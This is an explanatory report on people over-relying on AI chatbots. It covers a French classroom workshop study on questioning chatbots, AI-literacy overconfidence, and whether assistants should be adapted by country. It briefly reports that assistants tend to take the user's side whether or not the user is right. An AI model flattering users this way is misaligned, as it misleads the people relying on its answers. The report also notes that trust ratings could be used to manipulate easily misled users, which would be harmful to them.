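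Practice may work better than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a question would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it, and revised it if necessary. Two days later they solved science problems, each with a suggested question for the chatbot. Nobody told the pupils that some suggestions left out important details.

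| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good suggested question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a poor suggested question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a poor question | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The first two rows correspond to a d′ of about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without it, which would mean the pupils had become more selective. However, the workshop's effect on poor questions was not statistically significantly larger than its effect on good ones. The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers provide better evidence, as the workshop group distinguished more clearly between answers to good and poor questions. The school also assigned whole classes to the groups by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the pupils tested in each group may have differed from the start.

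Teaching people about AI can make them overconfident, even if they learn the material. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

These lessons addressed competence by teaching people that AI makes mistakes. So did the video explaining next-word prediction, which made viewers warier of contradictory answers but didn't make them right more often. People who believe that an assistant means well need a different lesson, for example that it tends to take the user's side whether or not the user is right. A product description could include this in one sentence. If regular users discount flattery because they have learned to expect it, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, that sentence might protect new users too.

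Some evidence supports teaching people to check answers. There is almost no evidence that correcting people's belief that machines are kind would reduce over-reliance, because none of these lessons tried to change that belief.

### Should an assistant behave differently in different countries?

Local adaptation makes the most sense for how an assistant expresses uncertainty. For example, a literal translation of "I think" can sound surer in Japanese than in English. Developers could ask speakers of each language how often they expect a statement with a given phrase to be right, then choose phrases that match the assistant's actual accuracy in that language. The phrasing should depend on the language of the conversation, so the assistant doesn't need to know the user's nationality.

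There is less reason to adjust how humanlike an assistant is. The finding that people in Brazil and Japan reacted in opposite ways to humanlike chatbots was only exploratory. A company might please more customers by making its assistant chatty in Brazil and formal in Japan, but nobody has shown that this would help customers reject wrong answers. There is also less reason to change how an assistant is introduced, because introductions have changed what people believe about a chatbot much more than what they do with its answers.

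National averages are also a poor guide to individuals. In the ten-country study, average ratings of how humanlike the same chatbot seemed differed by a little over half a standard deviation between the two groups of countries. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower-rating group would still rate the chatbot higher than a random person from the other group about 35% of the time. A setting based on a national average would therefore be wrong for many people in both groups.

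An average can also hide opposite reactions. If both versions in the finance experiment had the same mix of confident and less confident people, average acceptance would be 64.5% with constant advice and 64.4% when the AI sometimes declined to give it. A company that looked only at a country's average would conclude that declining made no difference, even though it had helped one group and possibly put off the other.

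Settings based on national trust surveys could even do harm. A developer who relied on the trust scores from the drone experiment would have given the fewest warnings to the Turkish students, who needed them most. Such settings also treat people as examples of their country. A Japanese user who enjoys a warm assistant might reasonably resent getting a cold one because of where they live.

Individual behaviour should be a better guide, but it is hard to interpret. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to recognise over-reliance from the sequence of a user's actions, using planted misinformation that resembled a model's natural errors. It is simpler to ask people. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest giving new users a short questionnaire about their confidence in their own skills, and Srinivasan and Thomason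 found that asking for trust ratings hardly changed how people used the advice. However, a company could also use trust ratings to identify the users who would be easiest to mislead, and Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such information to manipulate people.

The evidence from outside the West is limited. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited only in the UK and the United States, Ventura and colleagues only in the UK, and Clerc and colleagues at one school in France. Researchers tried two designs elsewhere, the route planner's highlighted display in Turkey and the chart of an AI's values in India, but they gave participants no wrong answers to follow.
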